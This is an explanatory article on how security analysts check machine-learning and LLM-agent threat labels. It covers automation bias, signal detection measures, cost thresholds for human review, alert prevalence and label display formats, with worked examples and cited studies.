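# Human checking of automated threat classifications: label choice, time pressure and confidence displays

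## What analysts check when a model labels a threat

Organisations use monitoring software to look for attacks on their computer networks. The software collects records of logins, file transfers and running programs, and raises an alert when activity matches a rule or departs from a statistical pattern. The alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and responds to attacks. An analyst there begins with triage, a quick first decision to close the alert, investigate it or escalate it, which means passing it on for deeper investigation. Increasingly, a machine-learning model processes the alert first and proposes a label, such as a type of attack, a false alarm or harmless activity. The analyst then accepts, changes or rejects the label, often within seconds or minutes. Researchers study how the design of this checking step affects the errors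 people make.

Analysts check a model's labels because acting on a wrong one can disable a system the business depends on. In *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*, Freitas and Gharib (2024) give 99% as an example of the confidence that fully automatic action would need, and they consider that level often impractical. In Microsoft's own tests, on incidents that were not in the model's training data, 87% of the proposed triage labels were correct, so an analyst who accepted every label would be wrong about one time in eight.

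### One alert, from login to decision

*Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) uses 73 simulated alerts modelled on real ones at the University of North Carolina Wilmington. In Event #66, the same user account signs in from Seattle and Moscow within 1.75 hours. Security staff call this pattern impossible travel, because the user would have had to cover about 8,400 kilometres at about 4,800 kilometres an hour, roughly five times the speed of an airliner. Over 24 hours, the account had four successful logins and one failed login from Seattle, and eleven successful and three failed from Moscow. Both connections came through ordinary telecom providers. The alert lists the likelihood of a virtual private network (VPN) as 0%. A VPN can make a login appear to come from another city by routing traffic through a server there.

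Roden and Layman count the event as a true alarm. Their caption also labels it password guessing, which they define as more failed than successful logins from at least one city. Neither city meets that definition. The numbers fit their simpler category of impossible travel. So even an answer key built by hand can contain a doubtful attack type, although this event is still a true alarm.

Before an analyst sees an impossible travel alert, the detector has usually discarded the easy cases. A travelling employee's phone may switch between hotel Wi-Fi and a roaming connection that runs through the home country, or a laptop at home may send some of its traffic through a company VPN abroad and the rest directly. *Detecting and Remediating Impossible Travel* (assafyatziv, 2022), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes how the company's detector filters activity. It groups a user's activity in one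 country into a "visit" and compares visits, leaving out addresses that belong to known VPN services and cloud providers. It then classifies each visit as normal or suspicious from the user's habits, the device and signals such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and raises an alert only if at least one visit looks suspicious. Analysts therefore see only the alerts that simple rules could not clear, and the detector also filters out any intruder whose visit resembled a normal one.

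Suppose a model now attaches three candidate labels to the Seattle and Moscow logins: stolen credentials, VPN use and a misconfigured tool. (Roden and Layman's participants saw no such labels.) Real tools can set off these alerts, and Portnox's *How to avoid impossible travel alerts in Entra ID* explains to the vendor's customers why its own authentication service can do so. Microsoft's *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts* prescribes the responses shown below for the other two labels. The response for the tool and the consequences of error follow from how the detector works.

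| Candidate label | Evidence that would support it | Response if the analyst accepts it | Cost if the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | The user could not have been in one of the cities | Suspend the user and reset the password | An employee loses access |
| VPN use | One address belongs to an approved VPN | Dismiss the alert and tag the VPN's address range | An intruder keeps access, and the detector may ignore later logins from that range |
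| Misconfigured tool | A sign-in product connects on the user's behalf | Dismiss the alert and correct the tool's settings | An intruder keeps access |

Confusing the two harmless explanations wastes some of an analyst's time on the wrong settings, but mistaking stolen credentials for either of them leaves the account open to the attacker. In Event #66, two fields give an analyst good grounds to reject "VPN use". The VPN likelihood is zero, and the provider is a telecom company, which Roden and Layman's guidance for participants treats as a sign that somebody is physically at the location.

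### Which labels change the response

The validity label, which records whether an alert reflects an attack, has the most direct effect because it determines whether analysts dismiss the alert or intervene. Microsoft distinguishes a true positive (confirmed malicious activity), a benign true positive (suspicious but authorised activity, such as a penetration test) and a false positive (activity that is not malicious). Intervention can involve changing a user's privileges, disconnecting compromised systems, removing malicious files and applying patches, according to *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024).

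Organisations draw the boundaries between these classes differently. Some analysts use "false alarm" only for an alert with no security event behind it. They call an alert a benign trigger when it correctly matches a rule but the organisation has chosen to tolerate the cause, such as old software it cannot yet replace. By that definition an untagged VPN could be a benign trigger, but Microsoft's guide classes it as a false positive. Yang, Chen and colleagues sorted a working SOC's alerts into the classes named in the title of their paper, *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* This separates successful attacks from failed attempts, which are hostile but may leave nothing to repair.

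Microsoft's instructions for handling incidents tell the analyst to choose the validity class first and then, for true alerts, a threat type, so that the security team can see patterns across incidents. The type changes the immediate response only where two types need different repairs. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, provides more specific labels, divided into tactics (what the attacker is trying to achieve) and techniques (how). The Seattle and Moscow logins would fall under the tactic "initial access" and probably the technique "valid accounts". The password needs resetting whether or not the analyst adds these labels, but they help the analyst decide what to look for next, such as unusual downloads.

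The alert in this example involves no malicious program, so a malware family name has no role. Family names matter when an alert concerns a file and the possible families call for different clean-up, as with a program that encrypts data and one that only displays advertising. Severity mostly changes how soon somebody looks at the alert. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe analysts who cope with long runs of low-value alerts by skimming for high severity and relying too heavily on the tool's score. The same survey describes the usual division of labour, in which Tier 1 analysts triage, Tier 2 investigate incidents, and Tier 3 hunt for threats that no alert has flagged. Technique and family labels are therefore most useful to the people who receive an escalated alert, and the first check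 can often be done without them.

### Errors in both directions

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation. An analyst would make one by dismissing the alert for Event #66 because the model wrongly ranked "VPN use" first. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. This would happen if the detector had raised no alert and an analyst reviewing the account for another reason overlooked the Moscow logins because they were not flagged. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, rejecting or ignoring a correct recommendation. An analyst weary of false alarms might close the alert even though the model had correctly suggested stolen credentials.

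An analyst can make a commission error without automation bias, by examining every field and independently reaching the same wrong answer as the model. To distinguish this from automation bias, a researcher needs to know what people decide about the same alert without the label, or at least which evidence the analyst opened before deciding.

Cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands, matters here because checking evidence takes effort that accepting a label does not. Researchers often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration on scales from 0 to 100. In the original procedure, they also compare the six scales in pairs, 15 comparisons in all, and each scale's weight is the number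 of times they chose it as the more important. The total score is the sum of each rating multiplied by its weight, divided by 15. Many researchers skip the weights and simply average the six ratings. The questionnaire records how demanding the work felt, so a low score could come from an analyst who checked easily and accurately or from one who accepted every label.

### Separating skill from willingness to escalate

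An error count combines how well an analyst can tell attacks from harmless activity with how readily the analyst escalates when unsure. Signal detection theory separates the two using the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The hit rate (H) is the share of real attacks that the analyst escalates, and the false-alarm rate (F) is the share of harmless alerts escalated.

The theory treats each alert as producing some impression of suspiciousness. Attacks produce stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap, and the analyst escalates whatever exceeds a personal cut-off. If both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, the distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity:

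d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.80) is 0.84. Response bias describes where the cut-off lies relative to the midpoint between the two averages:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

An analyst with a positive c is reluctant to escalate, and one with a negative c escalates readily. For example, two analysts might judge the same 100 alerts, 20 of which are attacks.

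| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks escalated, out of 20 | 16 | 19 |
| Harmless alerts escalated, out of 80 | 8 | 25 |
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.12 | 2.13 |
| Response bias, c | 0.22 | −0.58 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 88 | 74 |

The d′ values show that A and B distinguish attacks from harmless alerts equally well, although A makes many more correct decisions. B has a lower cut-off for escalating alerts, so B misses one attack, compared with A's four, but escalates 17 more harmless alerts. Which analyst an SOC should prefer depends on how harmful a missed attack is compared with an unnecessary investigation, which d′ does not measure.

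A displayed label can likewise affect either the analysts' cut-off (c) or their discrimination (d′). If "VPN use" on the screen makes analysts less willing to escalate any alert, hits and false alarms both fall and c rises. If the label helps them tell real VPN traffic from an intruder, d′ rises. Dutt and colleagues (2012), in an experiment summarised in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), trained one group on simulated alerts of which 52% were threats and another on a set with 12%. Both groups then judged a set with 32%. The group that had trained on more threats had more hits and fewer false alarms. A lower cut-off alone would have raised both rates, so the training seems to have improved discrimination.

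Security papers measure false alarms in different ways. Roden and Layman use "false alarm rate" for the share of displayed alerts that are false, so their 86% condition has a prevalence of 14%, meaning that 14% of the alerts an analyst sees are real attacks. Ndichu and colleagues define the false-positive rate as signal detection theory does, over harmless alerts only. In this form, d′ covers only a two-way choice, so an analyst who mistakes a misconfigured tool for a VPN is scored as correct, because both lead to dismissal.

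### How much the software leaves to the person

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out a ten-level scale of automation in their study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. It runs from a human who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores the human. Levels 2 to 5 describe most versions of the checking step. At level 2 the computer offers all the options, which for an alert would mean every label in the catalogue. At level 3 it narrows them to a few, such as the three candidates for the Seattle and Moscow logins. At level 4 it suggests one, such as "stolen credentials". At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, so clicking "confirm" suspends the account.

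Level 3 is worded differently in a version of the scale on SKYbrary, an aviation-safety reference site, where the computer puts the alternatives in order of priority. A ranking of every label still includes the right one, which a shortened list may have dropped.

One product can also operate at different levels for different decisions. Freitas and Gharib train separate models for the triage label and the recommended action. An analyst might therefore agree that the logins are malicious but decline to suspend the account, perhaps because its owner is restoring a failed server. If a single button approves both the label and the action, the analyst can't accept one without the other.

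### Attention, expertise and practice

The standard account of why people stop checking automation comes from a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. Researchers had mostly studied complacency, or poor monitoring of an automated system, separately from automation bias in decisions. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two problems overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. People then check the automation less, which does little harm until the automation fails. Parasuraman and Manzey also allowed that a person might look at contradicting information without taking it in.

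They concluded that complacency occurred in experts as well as novices, and that simple practice did not overcome it. They also found automation bias in both groups, whether people worked alone or in teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. For an SOC, this would mean that telling analysts to "always verify" and relying on their seniority are both weak safeguards.

The review's evidence came largely from aviation and from laboratory tasks modelled on it, with students, airline pilots and air traffic controllers as participants. The attentional explanation plausibly applies to Tier 1 analysts, who also handle competing demands with an aid that is usually right. The size of the effect may differ, though, because a pilot can often compare a warning with another instrument and soon learns whether it was true, while an analyst who dismisses a real intrusion may never find out.

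Later security research has applied these conclusions more than it has tested them. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers*, propose four conditions for adopting automation in an SOC, including regular appraisal of the automation's performance and training for analysts on the automated systems. The training condition is in some tension with the 2010 review. Training on the specific ways a tool fails may work better than general warnings, but Tilbury and Flowerday offer a framework and did not test this in an experiment.

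Unlike a cockpit alarm with fixed rules, Microsoft's triage model learns from labels that customers' analysts gave to past incidents. When the labels on one incident conflict, Freitas and Gharib use the majority label and resolve ties as true positives. If analysts accept wrong suggestions from the model, some of those errors could end up in its training data.

Data on analysts who check a model's threat labels are limited. Microsoft's public GUIDE dataset contains triage labels that customers' analysts gave to a million incidents, but it does not show what they examined before deciding. In Roden and Layman's experiment, 51 participants classified about three in four impossible-travel alerts correctly without seeing a model's label. Roden and Layman do not state the participants' occupations.

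## Deciding which alerts a person should check

An SOC that uses a model for triage can close an alert automatically, escalate it automatically, or have an analyst do a quick check first. An escalated alert still reaches a person, usually a Tier 2 investigator, so automatic escalation skips only the quick check. The best choice depends on how likely the alert is to be an attack, how serious each kind of mistake is, and how accurate the analyst is.

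### The cheapest action at each probability

Take the two automatic actions first. Let p be the probability that an alert is an attack, C_FN the cost of closing an attack (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of escalating a harmless alert (a false positive). Closing the alert costs p × C_FN on average, and escalating it costs (1 − p) × C_FP. Escalation is at least as cheap when

(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

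which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing an attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating an alert is a 1 in 11 chance (about 9.1%) that it is an attack. The SOC should then escalate an alert with a 10% chance of being an attack, even though nine in ten such alerts are harmless.

Suppose human review carries a loss of 0.2, on a scale where one false alarm counts as 1. If the reviewer never errs, review has that same loss whatever the alert turns out to be. Closing the alert has an expected loss of 10p, which exceeds 0.2 when p is above 0.02. Escalating it has an expected loss of 1 − p, which exceeds 0.2 when p is below 0.80. The SOC should therefore ask the reviewer when p is between 0.02 and 0.80.

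Real reviewers make mistakes, and these add to the expected loss. Analyst A, from the earlier example, misses 20% of attacks and escalates 10% of harmless alerts, so the expected loss from sending A an alert is 0.2 + (0.2 × 10)p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.3 + 1.9p. Analyst B distinguishes attacks from harmless alerts as well as A does but escalates more readily.

| Reviewer | Attacks missed | Harmless alerts escalated | Average cost of review | Review is cheapest for p between |
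|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 0.2 | 0.02 and 0.80 |
| Analyst A | 20% | 10% | 0.3 + 1.9p | 0.04 and 0.24 |
| Analyst B | 5% | 31% | 0.51 + 0.19p | 0.05 and 0.41 |

Because analyst A misses some threats, a quick check is a poor idea for very suspicious alerts. At p = 0.5, having A check an alert costs 1.25 on average, while escalating it immediately costs 0.5. The check reduces costs most at the 0.091 threshold, where it costs about 0.47 and either automatic action costs about 0.91. Even there, a check lowers the average cost only if the analyst's hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by more than 22 percentage points. Checks by an analyst below that margin would raise the SOC's costs at every probability.

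These boundaries depend on how bad checks and missed attacks are relative to false alarms. If a queue is so long that each check is as bad as 0.5 false alarms instead of 0.2, A's range shrinks to between 0.07 and 0.14. If a missed attack is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, A's range drops to between 0.0004 and 0.0035, because a 20% chance of missing such a harmful attack is worth taking only when an attack is very unlikely. The calculation assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated and that the analyst's error rates are the same for every alert. The second assumption is doubtful, since an alert that is hard for the model to classify may well be hard for the analyst too.

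### A simulation without analysts

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, applied the 0.091 threshold to UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of labelled network traffic. They trained two standard classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest, and simulated three displays. The baseline escalated alerts with a model score of at least 0.5. The "misaligned" display simulated an analyst who sees raw confidence scores and escalates only at 0.7 or above. The "aligned" display used calibrated scores and a threshold of 0.091. In the cost column, each missed attack counts as 10 and each false alarm as 1.

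| Model | Simulated display | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

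Nobody looked at a display in this study. The "misaligned" condition is a stricter threshold. Raising the threshold on the same scores cannot reduce misses, so the rise in misses for logistic regression follows largely from the set-up. For the random forest, the stricter threshold added only 109 misses, and the total cost fell slightly.

The aligned condition changes both the threshold and the calibration, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Its safety rule escalates any alert with a calibrated score between 0.45 and 0.55, but the rule never changes a decision because those alerts are already far above the 0.091 threshold for escalation. Chowdhury and Tanvir describe a follow-up with 25 students and 15 practitioners that they had not yet run. Their current results support using a low threshold when misses are especially harmful, but provide no evidence about how analysts react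 to confidence scores.

### When attacks are rare

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose a detector raises an alert for 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless events, and one event in 1,000 is an attack. In 100,000 events there are 100 attacks, and 99 of them set off alerts. The 99,900 harmless events set off another 999. Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts, about 9%, are for real attacks.

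An alert from this detector falls almost exactly on the 0.091 threshold, where a human check is most useful. Alerts in many SOCs probably fall much further from it. Stefan Axelsson described the base-rate problem for intrusion detection in 2000, and Ndichu and colleagues cite a recent measurement from one large operation in which only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack. At ten-to-one costs, checking the average alert there would not be worthwhile even with a perfect reviewer. It would become worthwhile only if a model first picked out a group of alerts in which attacks were about 200 times as common.

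The share of alerts that are false can also change how people judge them. Layman and Roden tested this in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. They recruited through mailing lists for computing students, a university's IT security office and two security courses, so most participants were probably students. Each of the 51 people in the analysis judged 50 impossible-travel alerts using a written guide. Half the alerts were false for 25 participants, and 86% were false for the other 26.

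Median precision, the share of a person's escalations that were real attacks, was 0.80 in the first group and 0.33 in the second. The second group also took longer, averaging 21.4 seconds per alert against 15.6. The hit rate, which Layman and Roden call sensitivity, did not differ significantly (means of 0.78 and 0.69).

Most of the fall in precision comes from the larger share of harmless alerts in the second group's set. The group means imply that the first group escalated about 28% of its harmless alerts. If people with that false-alarm rate and a hit rate of 0.78 judged the second group's 7 attacks and 43 harmless alerts, their precision would be about 0.31 without any change in behaviour. The second group's false-alarm rate was slightly lower, at about 23%. The larger share of harmless alerts may also explain the longer times, because harmless alerts could take longer to clear. Layman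 and Roden did not compare the times for the two kinds of alert.

The experiment could easily have missed a real change in the hit rate, because there were only seven attacks to find and each one changed a participant's hit rate by 14 percentage points. A prevalence of 14% may also be too high to show the effect. Sawyer and Hancock's 2018 study of an email task, *Hacking The Human*, included lower rates. Three groups received messages of which 20%, 5% or 1% were malicious, according to the review *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and Layman and Roden note that the effect appeared only at that level.

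Psychologists know this pattern well from visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate in an artificial baggage-screening task, and that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. Much of the effect comes from a shift in the cut-off. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports an experiment in which the hit rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40 when prevalence fell from 50% to 10%, while the false-alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.4%. Those averages give a d′ of about 2.3 at the higher prevalence and 2.4 at the lower, so people could tell targets from other objects about equally well at both. But c rises from 0.9 to 1.5, which means they were more reluctant to report a target when targets were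 rarer.

Searchers also look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes. An analyst might similarly close an alert after reading its summary, without opening the login history. The parallel is plausible, but an X-ray image shows the whole bag at once, whereas an analyst has to request most of the evidence about an alert.

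### What automatic closure leaves behind

A model that closes harmless alerts raises the prevalence of attacks among those that remain. *How one block of trials influences the next* describes the same pattern in breast screening, where cancer may be present in 0.5% of all images but is much more common among those singled out for a specialist. If the model also escalates the obvious attacks, the prevalence among the remaining alerts falls again. The following invented numbers show both steps.

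| Stage | Alerts left | Attacks among them | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any automatic action | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |
| After the model closes 9,000 alerts | 1,000 | 95 | 9.5% |
| After the model escalates 70 alerts | 930 | 35 | 3.8% |

The analyst now has 930 alerts to check instead of 10,000, and attacks are almost four times as common among them. But the model has removed the clearest attacks and the most clearly harmless alerts, so an analyst's accuracy on the full stream doesn't reliably predict their accuracy on the rest. Suppose analyst A misses 40% of attacks and escalates 20% of harmless alerts in this harder group. Review by A would then be worthwhile only for alerts with a probability of attack between about 6.5% and 12.5%. At the group's average of 3.8%, closing an alert would be better than asking A to check it.

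Nobody sees the five attacks among the 9,000 closed alerts unless the SOC also audits a sample of those alerts. The attacks could be similar to one another, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes. An intruder who found a reliable way to get an alert closed could also keep using it.

Sawyer and Hancock considered a different kind of filter, which blocks attacks before anyone sees them. As that filter improves, the attacks that get through become rarer and people become worse at spotting them. Automation can therefore make attacks easier or harder for analysts to spot, depending on whether it removes mostly harmless activity or mostly attacks.

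### Whether a check improves on the model

A check helps accuracy only if the analyst repairs more labels than he or she spoils. Let a be the share of labels the model gets right, r the share of its wrong labels that the analyst corrects, and b the share of its right labels that the analyst changes to wrong ones. The check changes accuracy by

(1 − a)r − ab

Microsoft's triage model gets 87% of labels right. An analyst who corrects half of its errors improves overall accuracy only if the analyst wrongly changes fewer than 7.5% of the correct labels. For a model that is right 97% of the time, that limit is about 1.5%.

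Automated triage in 2026 relies increasingly on agents, programs in which a large language model (LLM) chooses which logs to search before giving a verdict. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested six designs on 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack scenario, using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Five were common designs, and each missed at least 40.4% of the 225 attack alerts. The sixth was the team's own system, AIDA, in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third makes the final decision. AIDA missed 3.1%. If a missed attack counts as ten false alarms, the errors of the best common design would total 911, compared with 82 for AIDA and 1,022 for escalating every alert.

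The sample may make AIDA look better than it is, because it has few cases in which similar alerts have different explanations. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught two more attacks than AIDA did, with no false alarms, although nobody could have known that beforehand. On a second scenario with 337 alerts, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attacks. No analysts judged either set, so the results don't show whether a person would have done better.

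*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent at Amazon Web Services with human analysts. The agent detected 97.1% of 475 simulated attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of 319 harmless cases. According to the paper, Tier 2 analysts detect about 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. Those ranges come from unspecified "SOC operational data". The paper does not state how many analysts or alerts they cover, and the analysts did not judge the same cases as the agent. Detection rates are also hard to measure in live operations, because an SOC may never learn about the attacks it dismissed. The agent's results are inconsistent too, because its false alarms in the four attack categories add up to about 100, but the overall count is 85. The higher number would put its rejection rate at 69%, just below the human range.

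Microsoft's 87% figure has the opposite weakness. The reference labels came from customers' analysts, so every disagreement between the model and an analyst counts as a model error. None of these studies had analysts and a current model judge the same alerts, separately and together.

Finer labels probably leave more errors for a person to find. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.68 for matching evidence to malware families and 0.75 for extracting attack techniques. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the hit rate. The tasks came from benchmarks and threat reports, not from a triage queue.

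*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from other fields that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences between average scores in standard deviations (Hedges' g). People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). For decisions among fixed options, such as choosing a label, the loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27).

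The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research group in the analysis used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

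An October 2026 update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI and found similar results, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better performer. The loss figure comes from only 54 experiments. LLM agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other differences between the experiments could explain that.

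Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) object in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. In those conditions the human–AI combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and elsewhere it did worse (g = −0.17). The evidence for a difference is tentative, and no experiment in the set varied feedback directly. The objection is reasonable, but SOC analysts usually work without feedback, which is why Layman and Roden deliberately gave none. Triage therefore resembles the conditions in which the combination did worse.

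An SOC also cares about how serious mistakes are, which accuracy doesn't measure. In the earlier example of 100 alerts, analyst B made fewer correct decisions than A, but when a miss is weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm, B's mistakes total 35 and A's 48. A check could therefore lower accuracy and still be worthwhile if it prevented enough misses. It is most likely to do so where the analyst knows something the model can't look up. Tsegai and colleagues point out that some alerts stay ambiguous without information about an account's role or approved maintenance, which their agents did not have.

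### Disagreement between models

An SOC can run several models on the same alert and send it to a person when the models disagree. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common designs, and their results give an idea of how well this would work. All five dismissed 879 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, but they agreed on far fewer of the 225 attacks.

| Verdict of the five designs | Attacks | Harmless alerts | Share that are attacks |
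|---|---|---|---|
| All dismiss | 26 | 879 | 3% |
| Split | 167 | 143 | 54% |
| All escalate | 32 | 0 | 100% |

A split verdict is therefore a strong sign of an attack in this sample. The probability of an attack is above 0.24, the top of analyst A's range for a quick check, so under the cost rule the SOC should escalate all 310 split alerts directly. Attacks make up 18% of this sample. If they made up only 1%, as they might in another SOC, and the designs behaved the same way, about 5% of split alerts would be attacks. That is within A's range, so A should check those alerts first.

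The five designs ran on the same LLM and shared some of its weaknesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent designs would be. All five missed the same 26 attacks, compared with about 9 at most if their errors had been independent. Models from different developers might share fewer errors, but Tsegai and colleagues did not test mixed groups.

Empty search results can be another reason to have a person check an alert. When none of an agent's searches returned any records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attacks. Across all five, 18% of the alerts dismissed after empty searches were attacks, the same share as in the whole sample, so the searches had given the agents no evidence against an attack. An SOC could send all alerts with empty searches to an analyst, whatever the agent's verdict, since 18% is within the range where even analyst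 A's check is worthwhile.

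## Showing one label, a short list or every label

When an alert reaches an analyst, the SOC has to choose how much of the model's answer to display. Suppose the model wrongly ranks "VPN use" first for the Seattle and Moscow logins of Event #66, ahead of "stolen credentials" and "misconfigured tool". Four common formats would present this ranking differently. One is the top-k list, which shows a fixed number, k, of the model's highest-ranked labels.

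| Format | What the screen shows | What the analyst has to compare | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | "VPN use" and two buttons | One label with the evidence | Approving a wrong label that sounds plausible |
| Suggestion with a free answer | "VPN use" above an open choice of label | The suggestion with the analyst's own answer | Keeping the suggestion without forming an answer |
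| Top-k list (here k = 3) | The three labels in ranked order | The three labels with one another | Taking the top label, or the best of three when none is right |
| Full menu | Every label in the catalogue, unranked | The evidence with many definitions | Confusing similar labels, or missing the attack unaided |

An analyst deciding whether to approve the label "VPN use" only has to look for a reason to reject it. Event #66 contains two such reasons, in its VPN and provider fields, but a hurried analyst may not read either field. Rejecting the label rules out one harmless explanation but leaves open whether somebody stole the password or a tool misbehaved, and those need opposite responses. An interface with only approve and reject buttons therefore needs a further step after every rejection, which gives analysts a small reason to approve.

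With a free answer, analysts can enter "stolen credentials" only if they think of it. A three-label list includes that label, and seeing it beside "VPN use" can prompt them to check the VPN field. The full menu recommends no label, so analysts can't make a commission error by following a recommendation, but they can still make their own mistakes. Roden and Layman's participants, who saw no model label, misjudged about one in four impossible-travel alerts.

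### Approving a label or choosing one

Mahoney and Houpt (2019), in *Effects of Decision Type and Aid Accuracy on User Performance*, compared approving a suggestion with choosing freely after seeing one. The 44 students in their analysis played factory inspectors, accepting short bars on a screen and rejecting long ones. Each student worked without an aid, with an aid that suggested an answer, and with an aid whose suggestion the student had to agree or disagree with. One version of the aid was right 80% of the time and the other 95%, although the paper's discussion section gives 92% for the more accurate one. The table shows mean accuracy and median response time.

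| Aid's accuracy | Task | Choosing freely | Agreeing or disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | Easy | 84.8%, 639 ms | |
| No aid | Hard | 75.8%, 652 ms | |
| 95% | Easy | 91.4%, 669 ms | 93.0%, 657 ms |
| 95% | Hard | 86.5%, 693 ms | 89.3%, 657 ms |
| 80% | Easy | 85.3%, 657 ms | 82.7%, 811 ms |
| 80% | Hard | 78.7%, 692 ms | 77.5%, 834 ms |

With the weaker aid, students took about 150 milliseconds longer to agree or disagree than to choose freely, and made slightly more errors. On the easy task, agreeing or disagreeing was also less accurate than working alone. Mahoney and Houpt had predicted the delay, reasoning that a student who doubts the aid must first judge the bar and then compare that judgement with the suggestion. They conclude in their abstract that people were more accurate when choosing freely, but on average this was true only with the weaker aid, and people using the better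 aid were more accurate when agreeing or disagreeing.

This may be because some students with the better aid pressed "agree" almost at once whatever it suggested, while others took about as long as when they chose freely. Agreeing every time would have scored about 95%, higher than the average in any condition, so it was a sensible way to get answers right, but it would have caught none of the aid's mistakes.

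Mahoney and Houpt then fitted a model of decision-making in which evidence for each answer builds up until one answer reaches a boundary and the person gives it. A higher boundary means the person waits for more evidence. On the easy task, the boundary was 739, in the model's own units, when students had no aid. With the better aid, it was 803 when they chose freely and 689 when they agreed or disagreed. The same advice therefore seems to have made people more cautious in the first format and less cautious in the second. But the model treats all students as identical, and a single boundary poorly describes a group that mixes instant agreement with careful checking.

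Judging a bar in under a second is very different from reading login records, and SOC analysts would not notice a delay of 150 milliseconds. Blanket agreement is more worrying than the delay. Microsoft's triage model gets 87% of labels right, which puts its accuracy between those of the two aids, so the experiment doesn't indicate which format would suit it. The students also had only two possible answers, so rejecting one gave them the other, whereas an analyst who rejects one of several threat labels still has to choose among the rest.

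### Ranked options under time pressure

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman tested longer lists in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). Eighteen people chose, under time pressure, which enemy unit to attack and which friendly unit should attack it. One of four automated aids supplied relevant information but made no recommendation. The other three ranked the possible pairings; one displayed all of them, one the top three and one only the best. The aids were right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

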